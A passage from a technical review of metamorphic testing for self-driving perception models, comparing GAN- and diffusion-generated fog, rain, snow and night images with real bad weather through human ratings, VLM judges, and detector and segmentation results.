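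If testers can control the density of the fog, they can use a series of densities to find where a model starts to fail. They can also find where the steering angle should no longer be expected to stay the same. In light fog the correct angle is the same as without fog, but once the fog hides the road, no angle is safe at speed and the car should slow down or stop.

For a speed model, the natural relation would be that the speed never rises as the fog gets denser. RMT already supports a similar relation for an approaching pedestrian, where the speed must fall and then fall again. A graded fog test would combine the two ideas, but neither team describes one.

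### How to compare two sets of boxes

Even a harmless change to the image can move an object detector's boxes by a few pixels, so a test can't demand identical outputs. The usual solution is to measure how much two boxes overlap, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one of them covers.

If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. They count as the same object at the commonly used threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.75.

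Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a consistency test on this measure. Their tool, MetaOD, pastes an extra object into a photograph without covering anything already there. It then ignores the new object and checks whether the detector still finds all the others. The detections in the original photograph serve as the correct answer, so the test needs no human labels.

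MetaOD scores the match with mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a reference box, and recall is the share of reference boxes that the detector found. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and adding the boxes from most to least confident produces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under this curve, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all categories. MetaOD reports a failure whenever mAP is below 100%.

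Wang and Su tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of 292,206 altered images, 38,345 (13%) caused failures. A failure could be a wrong category, a badly placed box, a missed object or a false detection. Wang and Su checked about 800 images by hand and found only missed objects or false detections. Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, check category, position and recognition separately, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

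MetaOD does not change the weather, but its scoring would also work for translated images. However, the scoring can miss false detections. If the detector finds every real car and also reports one that isn't there, but with less confidence than any of the real ones, average precision stays at 100% because it reaches full recall before the false box is counted. A tester who cares about false detections would need to count them separately.

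### Four cars by day, three by night

Suppose a detector reports four cars in a daytime photograph and three in its night version, and the three match three of the daytime boxes. Compared with the daytime output, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and average precision is about 0.75, so MetaOD's criterion would report a failure. The tester could instead compare the night output with the labels that people drew on the source image. The two comparisons can disagree:

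| What happened to the fourth car | Compared with the daytime output | Compared with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| It is visible at night, but the detector missed it | One car lost | One car missed |
| The GAN erased it | One car lost | One car missed |
| The GAN drew it, but it is too dark for anyone to see | One car lost | One car missed |
| It never existed, and the daytime box was a mistake | One car lost | No error |

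Labels show that the detector improved at night in the last case. If the photograph contains a fifth car that the detector misses both by day and by night, only the labels show the error, because the detector's two outputs agree about that car.

But using labels alone would also count that fifth car as a miss caused by darkness. The fairest way to measure the effect of darkness is probably to count the labelled cars that the detector found by day and missed at night.

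Neither comparison separates the first three cases, so a person has to look at the translated image. Only the first case is clearly the detector's fault: the person can easily see the car, so the detector should have found it. If the person can't easily see the car, brightening the image may help. If an outline appears, that would mean the GAN kept the car but made it dark. An empty road would suggest that the GAN erased the car, a problem AugGAN was designed to reduce.

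A car too dark to see, such as an unlit parked car, is still a hazard, but retraining the detector won't help if the camera didn't record the car. The remedy is to drive more slowly or add another sensor, such as radar.

### Traffic lights hidden by fog

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic-light detectors by adding rain, snow, fog and other effects to photographs from two datasets. A detector should report the same position and colour for each light when bad weather is added. But if TigAug changes a red light to green, the detector must report green.

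TigAug came seven years after DeepRoad, but it still adds rain, snow and fog with filters from the image-processing library imgaug rather than with a GAN.

Lu and colleagues define their weather relation as a match between two outputs, but their main results compare the detectors' mAP before and after each change. They average mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which penalizes badly placed boxes more than a threshold of 0.50 alone would. The weather effects lowered mAP by an average of 42.6% across four detectors, and fog alone lowered it by 50.3%.

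Part of that loss came from the altered images rather than the detectors. Graduate students inspected the altered images from one of the datasets and judged fewer than 10% of the rainy ones unnatural, but at least 32% of the snowy and foggy ones. In many of these, the snow or fog hid the traffic lights even from people. After removing the unnatural images, Lu and colleagues scored one detector on the rest, and its mAP fell by less.

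Traffic lights are especially easy to obscure because they take up few pixels. Fog can hide a distant light while leaving the road clearly visible, so an image that fairly tests steering may not fairly test traffic light detection.

### Few studies of detectors, lanes and segmentation

Few studies have tested detectors on weather generated by a GAN. Of the 91 studies in Song and colleagues' survey, three specifically target object detection and eight transform existing scenes. Only one, by Amini and Nejati, does both, and it translates between simulated and real images instead of changing the weather. One exception is a detector study involving Volkswagen, discussed later.

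Some newer work uses diffusion models. According to the survey, Jiang and colleagues search for combinations of factors such as fog, rain and time of day that make detection difficult, then generate the images with Stable Diffusion. *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses diffusion models, altering camera images to test obstacle detection and path planning.

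Segmentation has received even less attention. The survey describes one relevant tool, DILLEMA, by Baresi and colleagues. It converts an image into a caption, and a language model then picks details, such as the weather, that could change without affecting the correct answer for the task. A diffusion model redraws the image to match the new caption.

The correct output depends on the task. If snow covers a road, a segmentation network should still label those pixels as road, provided its makers define road as the surface that cars drive on. A program that looks for painted lane markings should report none, because the snow hides them. But a program that estimates where the lane runs should give the same answer as before, using the kerb or the tracks of other cars. Two lane-finding programs could therefore need different tests for the same snowy image, one where the output should change and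 one where it should stay the same.

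## Are the translated images realistic, and do they keep the right answer?

Many GAN images of bad weather look like photographs to people. Whether they keep the right answer is much less certain, because hardly anyone has checked. Every relation described so far, whether it expects the same steering angle or a lower speed, assumes that the translated image still shows the source road. Zhang and colleagues judged by eye that DeepRoad's images kept the shape of the road and the trees, but did not measure it.

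### TACTIC's questionnaire

Li and colleagues tested realism with an online questionnaire completed by 12 people from industry and 22 students. It covered 80 artificial images, 20 each from TACTIC, DeepRoad, DeepTest and the driving simulator PreScan. The first question paired each artificial image with a real photograph and asked which was more realistic. Participants could also answer that both were realistic or both unrealistic.

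People could not tell the artificial image from the real one in 44% of TACTIC's pairs and 41% of DeepRoad's. They found the real photograph more realistic in 94% of DeepTest's pairs and 86% of PreScan's. Li and colleagues do not say which answers make up the 44%. If "both unrealistic" is among them, the figure overstates the realism of TACTIC's images. For the second question, people saw only the artificial images and said which weather or time of day each one depicted. TACTIC and DeepRoad again did better than the other two.

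Neither question was about whether the road still bent the same way. A network that swapped left and right bends could have scored just as well, because a snowy bend looks equally real in either direction. An image too dark to show the road could also have passed, since real night photographs can be that dark.

TACTIC's search selects styles that cause errors, and some of those styles may lie outside the range that MUNIT learned in training. The questionnaire is fairly good evidence against this if the 20 images people rated came from the selected styles, because TACTIC's images would then look about as real as DeepRoad's while causing several times as many errors. If the images came from random styles, the questionnaire is no evidence either way. Li and colleagues describe the images as TACTIC's own, which suggests the selected styles, but the main text of their paper does not confirm it.

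Even then, 20 images would be a small sample. A single run has four styles for each combination of five conditions, three steering models and two coverage measures, which makes 120 styles, so the images can represent at most a sixth of them.

### House numbers that became other numbers

Riccio and Tonella asked people for the right answer, but for image classifiers rather than driving models. They recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each image, two people either chose what it showed or rejected it as not belonging to the classifier's task. All the images of handwritten digits and house numbers originally showed a 5.

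The table gives the share of images that people accepted as valid, and the share of those that were still a 5. It leaves out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
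| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, and DeepJanus redraws a digit's outline. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations are the most similar to weather translation because they change values inside a generative network. People accepted 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as genuine, but more than 90% of those showed a different number from the original.

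The third task used everyday photographs, all of which started as pictures of a pizza. At least 83% of each generator's valid images kept their label. The automatic validators accepted all of these photographs, including six that both assessors had rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that such images combine familiar small details into something meaningless to a person.

These results show that an image can look entirely genuine and still have a different right answer. The percentages don't apply to driving, though, because a small change of shape can turn one digit into another, whereas a weather translator starts from a complete road scene and its training encourages it to keep the layout.

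Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad did poorly because it let values inside the generative network leave the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents. TACTIC's style codes may also leave their usual range, but TACTIC doesn't alter the content code, so it should damage the layout of the road less often.

### Why lost labels pile up among the failures

Riccio and Tonella examined only images that counted as classifier errors. This probably raised the share of images that no longer matched their original label, because if a 5 is changed so much that it becomes a 1, a classifier that correctly reads it as a 1 appears to be wrong. A steering test selects images in the same way.

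Suppose a network translates 1,000 images and makes the original label wrong for 50 of them, for example by altering a bend. A good steering model follows the altered road, so its angle changes on 45 of those 50. It also makes real mistakes on 95 of the other 950 images. The tester records 140 inconsistencies. Of these, 45 (32%) are false alarms, although only 5% of the translated images had wrong labels.

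The problem gets worse as the steering model gets better. If the model had failed on only 10 of the sound images, 45 of the 55 inconsistencies (82%) would have been false alarms. (The numbers are invented, and none of the weather studies makes this calculation.)

The tester therefore has to examine the reported failures directly, because they can be untrustworthy even when the rate of spoiled images is low. For example, people could mark the edges of the lane in the translated images from a random sample of inconsistent pairs, without seeing the source images. Comparing their marks with the source images would show how often the road had changed. With 100 pairs, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

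DeepTest includes a manual check of the errors it reports. Zhang and colleagues report no such check for DeepRoad, and the main text of the TACTIC paper doesn't mention one either.

### What people think of newer generators

*AutoMT* had 15 licensed drivers compare 118 altered driving videos with the originals and rate how realistic each altered video was, based on its visual quality and its consistency with the original. The mean rating was 3.61 out of 5, and 64.5% of the videos scored above neutral. Agreement between the drivers was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

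These videos were made with diffusion models and a video generator, not GANs, and many of the changes added pedestrians or signs instead of altering the weather. The drivers also saw only cases that had passed automatic checks, so an unfiltered sample would probably have scored lower. Of the cases made from German recordings, 41% passed, as did 48% of those from California. The rest failed mainly because the intended change did not show up in the image.

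The drivers' comments show that a single realism score can mix complaints about whether the scene stayed the same with other complaints. In one case, the image editor added pedestrians but removed some trees, and a driver objected that the scene was no longer the same. *AutoMT* counts this as harmless because the trees had no bearing on the test. Another driver marked a video down because pedestrians rarely walk on that kind of road, and a third case looked blurry and unnaturally smooth.

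The same drivers also judged whether the driving model's predicted motion was reasonable in the altered video. They agreed with the test in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The test flagged 44.1% of cases as violations, and the drivers found the model's behaviour reasonable in a third of those. In one flagged case, the model kept its speed after snow appeared, and the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. So a false alarm can come from the test's rule even when nothing is wrong with the image.

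*Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of adding rain to street photographs. TPSeNCE is a GAN translator, while PBR and Cityscapes-Rain calculate the rain from physical models. The paper's own method, CascadeRS, uses existing networks to estimate distances and find the ground, then draws reflections, puddles, fog and streaks by fixed rules.

The study had 77 participants. When they rated images one at a time, TPSeNCE received 4 or 5 out of 5 in 60.3% of ratings and CascadeRS in 60.9%. Real rain scored highest. The participants then ranked four versions of the same scene, with 4 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. The published totals imply 924 rankings, which gives these averages:

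| Method | Points per ranking |
|---|---|
| CascadeRS | 2.18 |
| TPSeNCE | 1.86 |
| Cityscapes-Rain | 1.74 |
| PBR | 1.22 |

A method placed at random would average 1.75, so the GAN did only slightly better than chance. Even this result overstates how well it did, because Tijink and colleagues first discarded TPSeNCE images with obvious faults, such as puddles that lay off the road or did not fit the perspective. They wanted to avoid penalising TPSeNCE for these faults, but they did not filter CascadeRS's images in the same way. A tester who translates thousands of frames can't inspect every one, and the misplaced puddles suggest that a GAN can disturb the geometry a steering model relies on.

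CascadeRS draws over the original pixels, so it can't move the road, but it can hide useful information. By its published formula, the reflection makes up 75% of the road's appearance at the standard setting, which leaves lane markings with about a quarter of their original contrast even before the fog and streaks are added. Tijink and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Real wet roads hide markings too, so the image may be realistic, but a tester would still need to check that a driver could see where to steer.

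### DeepRoad's check for unfamiliar images

Automatic checks are attractive because people can't rate tens of thousands of frames. DeepRoad includes one, which Zhang and colleagues call input validation. They designed it for use in a moving car, where it would recognise images unlike the steering model's training data and ask the driver to take over. In their experiment, it worked as follows:

1. Take 600 training images and 600 new images, and shrink them all to 120×90 pixels.
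2. Run each image through VGGNet, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. The output of one inner layer is a set of feature maps, each showing where in the image a certain pattern occurs. These describe the content.
3. Take the feature maps of another layer and calculate their Gram matrix, G = F · Fᵀ, where each row of F is one feature map written out as a list. Each entry of G measures how strongly two patterns occur in the same places. This describes the texture, or style.
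4. Join both descriptions into one long list of numbers per image. Reduce each list to three numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images differ most.
5. Measure the distance from each new image to all 600 training images, and average the 100 smallest distances. Reject the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

If d₍ₖ₎(i) is the k-th smallest distance from image i to a training image, and θ is the threshold, the check accepts the image when

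(1/100) · (d₍₁₎(i) + d₍₂₎(i) + … + d₍₁₀₀₎(i)) < θ.

The Gram matrix doesn't record where features appear in an image. Suppose two feature maps cover four positions and have the values (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The matrix multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. The first list with itself gives 1 + 4 = 5, the first with the second gives 1 + 2 = 3, and the second with itself gives 1 + 1 = 2. Mirroring the image would reverse both lists but leave all three totals the same. The content features do record positions, but the check compares each image with the training set as a whole, not with its own source image, so it can't show whether a translated image has kept its label.

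With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected 100% of real rainy images, 85% of real snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones. It needed the VGGNet features, because when Zhang and colleagues applied PCA without them, the rainy and snowy images no longer separated from the training images.

The check may have responded partly to a different camera or place, not just to the weather. The rain and snow images came from YouTube videos, while the sunny images came from Udacity's recordings, like the training data. The experiment didn't include sunny frames from YouTube, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

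The check would also be awkward to use in a car. It rejected a fifth of ordinary sunny frames, so a driver would get many needless warnings. The PCA needs a batch of 600 new images, which would take half a minute to collect with a camera recording 20 frames a second.

### Errors on images that the check would reject

Zhang and colleagues ran the check only on real images. If their translated images resemble real rain and snow as closely as they believe, the check should reject most of the translated images too. In that case, they counted thousands of errors on images that, by their own standard, the steering models should never have to handle. Riccio and Tonella give the example of an animal classifier that receives a picture of a car. It will still name an animal, but testers learn little from that error about how well it recognises animals.

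One reply is that such errors still show where a model must not be used. The Udacity models output a steering angle in any weather and have no built-in check for snowy roads. If a model's predictions become erratic in snow, its owner has a good reason to keep it off snowy roads or to add a check that hands control to the driver. This fits the purpose Zhang and colleagues give for input validation.

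The reply is convincing, but it means that the counts reflect the limits of models trained in sunshine, rather than faults in weather the models were built for. The reply also holds only if the translated snow affects a model as real snow would.

DeepRoad's two parts would have been more informative if they had been used together. The most dangerous translated images are those that the check accepts and the steering model gets wrong, because the car would carry on driving. Such cases are a real possibility, since the check accepted 15% of real snowy images. The check's distances could also have been used to test realism, since translated snow should lie about as far from the training images as real snow does. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

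### Image-quality scores and driving errors

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested whether 13 standard scores for the quality of generated images predict the errors of driving networks. Their translators turned simulator images into realistic ones rather than changing the weather. Each simulated image had a matching real photograph, so the researchers could measure how much a network's behaviour differed between the translated image and the photograph.

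They trained CycleGAN and pix2pix, an older GAN that learns from paired images, and saved each model at three stages of training. They then tested a vehicle detector on 1,064 image pairs and a steering network on 197 pairs from an indoor track for model cars.

Ten of the scores compare single images, and Lambertenghi and Stocco found these highly inconsistent across tasks and translators. For example, the peak signal-to-noise ratio is higher when the pixels of two images are more alike, so higher scores should go with smaller driving errors. They did for steering on CycleGAN's images, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.45. But higher scores went with worse vehicle detection on pix2pix's images, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35.

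The other three scores compare whole sets of images and did better, but their results did not transfer between tasks either. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images, correlated at 0.64 with steering errors but only 0.24 with detection errors. Each correlation appears to rest on just six points, one for each translator at each stage, so it is very uncertain.

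Single-image scores are also hard to use in weather testing, because nobody has a photograph of the same moment in snow to compare with the translated image. A tester could use the sunny source instead, but then any snow the network added would make the score worse.

A score designed by Lambertenghi and Stocco looks more useful. They trained a segmentation network to mark the parts of an image that matter for the task, then measured how much its maps of the original and translated images differed. The best version compared only the road for steering and only vehicles for detection. It was the only score whose correlation with prediction errors stayed positive and reasonably stable for both tasks and both translators, ranging from 0.15 to 0.57.

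This comes close to an automatic test of label preservation. A reversed bend or an erased car would change the segmentation map, even if the image looked perfect. To use the test on weather changes, though, a tester would need a segmentation network that works in snow and darkness. Otherwise, the network's mistakes would look like changes to the scene.

### A jury of vision-language models

Another option is to have vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, judge realism. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used three of them. It compared two image-filter libraries, imgaug and albumentations, with four generative editors that follow written instructions, but did not test a GAN. Each method added fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear-day photographs.

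The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each altered image with its source and could accept the altered one only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. TACTIC's questionnaire lacked the second requirement.

As a separate measure, Ruck and colleagues converted each image into a list of numbers x with a network called CLIP. For each condition k, they calculated the mean μₖ of real images and a matrix Σₖ describing how those images vary. The distance of a new image from the real ones is then

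dₖ(x) = √((x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)).

They subtracted the same distance calculated for all the bad-weather images together, to reduce the effect of features common to every road scene. A lower result means the image is closer to real photographs of its condition.

| Method | Accepted by all judges, on average | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8% | 85.0% | 53.7 |
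| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 74.4% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 62.5% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 38.1% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 1.3% | 201.5 |
| albumentations | 24.2% | 1.3% | 299.6 |

The generative editors score well above the filters on both measures, but a different editor scores best on each. The judges differ in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather photographs but only 43.8% of the altered images, so it may detect flaws that the others miss. Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank methods, not as absolute measures of quality, and they did not compare the judges with people.

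The judges accepted real snow 91.7% of the time, slightly less often than snow from Qwen or Flux (both 92.5%). Ruck and colleagues point out that light snow in a real photograph can be hard to recognise, while an editing model may exaggerate it. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the generated snow is more realistic. If it is exaggerated, a driving model could fail more often on the generated images than in an ordinary snowfall.

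The distance measure is less reliable for night images. The judges accepted 95.8% of the night images from the two best editors, but every method's night images were at least 65 times as far from the reference set as real ones were. Ruck and colleagues suspect that CLIP reacts mainly to overall colour and brightness.

Tijink and colleagues found similar disagreements about TPSeNCE, the GAN in their study. People ranked it second of four, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked it joint last. Its FID score was better than that of CascadeRS when measured against one collection of real rain photographs and worse when measured against another.

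The reasons for rejection may be the most important result for testers. When the judges rejected an imgaug image, 97.5% of the time they objected only to its unrealistic look. For Qwen and GPT-Image-1, the two editors whose reasons Ruck and colleagues break down, changed scene content was the only objection in 66.7% and 74.0% of rejections, respectively. Given the acceptance rates, the judges rejected about 3.5% of all Qwen images and 10.5% of all GPT-Image-1 images for changed content alone.

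Those rates are low for many purposes but may be too high for testing a reliable model. In DeepRoad's snow test, Rwightman was inconsistent on only 1.6% of frames. If an editor alters the scene more often than that, false alarms could outnumber real failures. Much depends on what changes, since a missing car matters more than a missing tree. None of these studies measured how often a GAN makes such changes when it translates the weather.

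## Do failures on translated images match failures in real rain, snow and darkness?

Failures on translated images match real ones only partly, as far as anyone has checked. In the most direct comparison, a detector's overall score was nearly the same on translated night images as on real ones, but its scores for cars, large vehicles and motorbikes each differed by a factor of two or more. Artificial bad weather works better for the easier task of predicting which of several models will cope best.

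An image can look real without affecting a model as real weather would. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the sprinklers that imitate rain on test tracks. It first compares the size and speed of the drops with those of natural rain, then checks whether lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, responds as it does in natural rain.

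The second check matters even when the water is real. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which lidar lost sight of a target as the artificial rain got heavier, but partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed this to the nozzles, which produced different drops and spray patterns at different settings. Without that explanation, a tester would have mistaken an effect of the equipment for an effect of rain. Translated images need the second check just as much as the first, but human ratings of realism cover only the first.

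### A night test with a Volkswagen camera

Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021) carried out the second check for night in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*. They recorded about eight hours of highway driving and labelled 3,959 images, 299 of them taken at night. Fog and rain were too rare in the recordings to analyse.

Xu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on 3,511 of the day images. They then tested it on 149 real night images and on the 149 remaining day images, which a CycleGAN had turned into night. The CycleGAN had been trained on day and night images from two public datasets, and they trained it further on 1,800 pairs of unlabelled images from their own camera. They chose the final version of the CycleGAN by eye, which doesn't ensure that its images affect a detector as real darkness does.

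The scores in the table are mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues trained the detector five times, and the ± figures are the standard deviations over these runs.

| Class | Objects, real night | Objects, translated night | Score, real night | Score, translated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 ± 0.033 | 0.392 ± 0.052 |
| Big vehicles | 227 | 180 | 0.132 ± 0.040 | 0.051 ± 0.010 |
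| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 ± 0.058 | 0.119 ± 0.038 |
| All | 2,294 | 1,197 | 0.205 ± 0.021 | 0.188 ± 0.026 |

The overall scores agree because the errors cancel. On translated images, the score for cars is 0.203 too high, while those for big vehicles and motorbikes are 0.081 and 0.175 too low. These errors sum to −0.053, so the average over the three classes is about 0.02 too low.

The cancellation also depends on mAP weighting every class equally, so that 12 motorbikes count as much as 2,055 cars. Weighting each class by its number of objects, which Xu and colleagues do not do, gives averages of about 0.18 for real night and 0.34 for translated night. By that measure, the translated images make the detector look almost twice as good at night as it is.

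The motorbike scores are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Missing one of 12 motorbikes lowers recall by 8 percentage points, and the standard deviations measure only the variation between training runs. They don't account for which 12 motorbikes happened to be on the road. The detector was also trained on only 58 motorbikes, according to the supplement by Xu and colleagues. For cars, though, the gap is several times the standard deviation and is based on about 3,000 objects.

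A tester with only the translated images would have reached the right broad conclusion, that a detector trained on daytime images loses more than two thirds of its score at night. The daytime score in this comparison, 0.643, comes from a detector in the same study that had also trained on translated night images, but these hardly affected its daytime performance.

### Twice as many cars

The two test sets show different roads, so the gap between the scores does not measure translation error alone. The translated images keep the traffic of the day photographs and average 6.7 cars each, while the real night images average 13.8. Busy roads probably contain more cars that are far away or partly hidden, which are harder to detect. Xu and colleagues also think the differences between classes come from the different mix of objects.

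The 150 night images that Xu and colleagues set aside for training contain 1,021 cars, or 6.8 per image, almost exactly the density in the translated set. The night test images must therefore have come from unusually busy stretches of road. A night test set with traffic similar to that in the translated set would have made the comparison much fairer, though they do not mention this.

The detector made the same error on real and translated night images. It sometimes missed a truck, or found only its lower half and labelled it a car. Xu and colleagues suggest this happens because the recording car's headlights light only the lower part of a tall vehicle. Testers hope translated images will reveal weaknesses like this one, which has a plausible physical cause and also appears in real darkness. But the paper shows only one real and one translated example, and does not report how often the error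 occurs in either set. Xu and colleagues call their results on testing inconclusive.

### What real bad weather does to detectors

A larger study shows how detectors trained in clear weather behave on real images, without any translation. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. The table gives the percentage by which each detector's mAP fell below its score on clear BDD100K images:

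| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

Night was the hardest condition for every detector, and DETR, which was also the weakest in clear weather, lost the most. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the weather and the light, but the 62.9% also includes any effect of the change in camera and location. BDD100K's videos came from tens of thousands of drivers, while ACDC's were filmed in Switzerland with a single model of GoPro camera.

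The fog results are a reason for caution because fog hides distant objects, yet four of the five detectors lost almost no performance in it. YOLO11m even improved slightly, from 0.682 to 0.688, which the table shows as 0% because the formula counts any improvement as no loss. The most likely explanation is that ACDC's foggy scenes are easier in other ways.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, found evidence for this within ACDC. Their detector, trained on all of ACDC's conditions, scored 53.0 out of 100 in fog but only 32.3 in clear weather. They found that the clear images contained smaller objects and more of the kinds that are hard to detect. Comparing two pools of real images can therefore mislead in the same way as the Volkswagen comparison.

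Mahin and colleagues' results by class nevertheless help to interpret that study. At night, their detectors lost 22% to 34% of their score for cars, 77% to 88% for buses and 73% to 91% for trucks. For the Volkswagen detector, the daytime scores of 0.865 for cars and 0.605 for big vehicles imply these losses:

| Class | Loss on translated night images | Loss on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 55% | 78% |
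| Big vehicles | 92% | 78% |

In both the translated images and ACDC, scores fall much less for cars than for large vehicles, but Volkswagen's real night images don't show this pattern. This suggests that busy roads, rather than a bad translation, account for much of the gap in the car scores. The evidence is weak because the detectors differ and ACDC's night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. None of these researchers makes the comparison.

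### Predicting which model copes best

A tester may not need the exact score in snow if the test can identify the most robust of several models. Two studies have examined this for segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class. Both took networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear-weather street images, and correlated their scores in artificial bad weather with their scores in real bad weather. The scores are mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, averaged over the classes.

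Scores on translated and real images can be perfectly correlated even if the failures don't match. Suppose three networks score 60, 50 and 40 on translated snow and 30, 20 and 10 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but each network scores 30 points higher on the translated images, and the networks may fail on completely different objects in the two sets of images.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested simple filters. They applied 15 of them, including blur and noise as well as weather, to Cityscapes images at medium strength and compared the networks' scores with those on ACDC. The average over all 15 filters had a correlation of 0.759 with the real scores. For individual pairs, the results varied greatly:

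| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness filter's low correlation is unsurprising, since the filter is a poor stand-in for night and does not add headlights or street lamps. A picture of frost laid over the image predicted the ranking of models in real fog better than artificial fog did. The snow filter had the highest correlation, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that its images look different from real snow to a human observer. For ranking models, then, an image's effect on them matters more than its resemblance to the weather. These filters are not GANs, so the numbers cannot be applied to DeepRoad or TACTIC, but they suggest that a method should be checked separately for each kind of weather.

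Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, come closer, because one of their methods is a GAN. They tested 40 segmentation networks on Cityscapes scenes converted by a translation GAN called TSIT, and on new images that the diffusion model Stable Diffusion drew to fit the label maps of Cityscapes scenes. The correlations with the networks' scores on real ACDC images were:

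| Method | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSIT (GAN) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

These correlations are useful only if they are higher than the correlation from ranking the networks by their scores on ordinary clear images. At night, the correlation for clear images is less than half that for the diffusion images. In fog, clear images did about as well (0.78) as those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.77), and a fog filter from the collection that Agnihotri and colleagues used did worse (0.70). The filter's correlation is still about twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for fog, so the result seems to depend heavily on which networks and filter settings the researchers choose.

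The GAN achieved this result even though its images score badly for realism. By FID, which compares the features of two sets of images, TSIT's night images were further from real ACDC nights (254) than the original daytime photographs were (237). Loiseau and colleagues attribute the generally high FID values to different street layouts. A tester who rejected the GAN because of its FID would have lost a useful way to rank models.

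Agreement is weaker for some classes, as it was in the Volkswagen study. For the diffusion images, Loiseau and colleagues found night-time correlations of 0.71 for cars and 0.82 for traffic signs, but only 0.32 for buses and 0.39 for motorcycles. They point out that buses are rare in the night images. A tester could therefore trust such a test to pick the better network overall, but not the one that is better at finding buses.

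Artificial images can also mislead about which weather is hardest. *t-RAIN* (2023) reports that pedestrian detectors did best in snow on real photographs, with an average precision of 82.7 out of 100, but worst in snow on artificial images. These came from WEDGE, a dataset made with generative vision-language models rather than by translating photographs. The paper leaves the cause open. The generated images may contain anomalies that never occur in real snow, or they may reveal weaknesses in the detectors that the real photographs did not trigger.

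### Why better training is not proof of better testing

Many papers offer a different kind of evidence for translated images: a model trained on them does better in real bad weather. Shapiro and colleagues, who work at Bosch, give a recent example. They used an extended version of UNIT, the network behind DeepRoad, and taught it mainly with pairs of clear and bad-weather images from a driving simulator. It then converted ACDC's clear photographs into fog, rain and night. They combined these images with others from a diffusion model and simple filters, trained a segmentation network on the mixture and tested it on real ACDC images. The scores are mean IoU out of 100:

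| Training images | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Clear and simple filters | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Clear and the full mixture | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Clear and real bad weather | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

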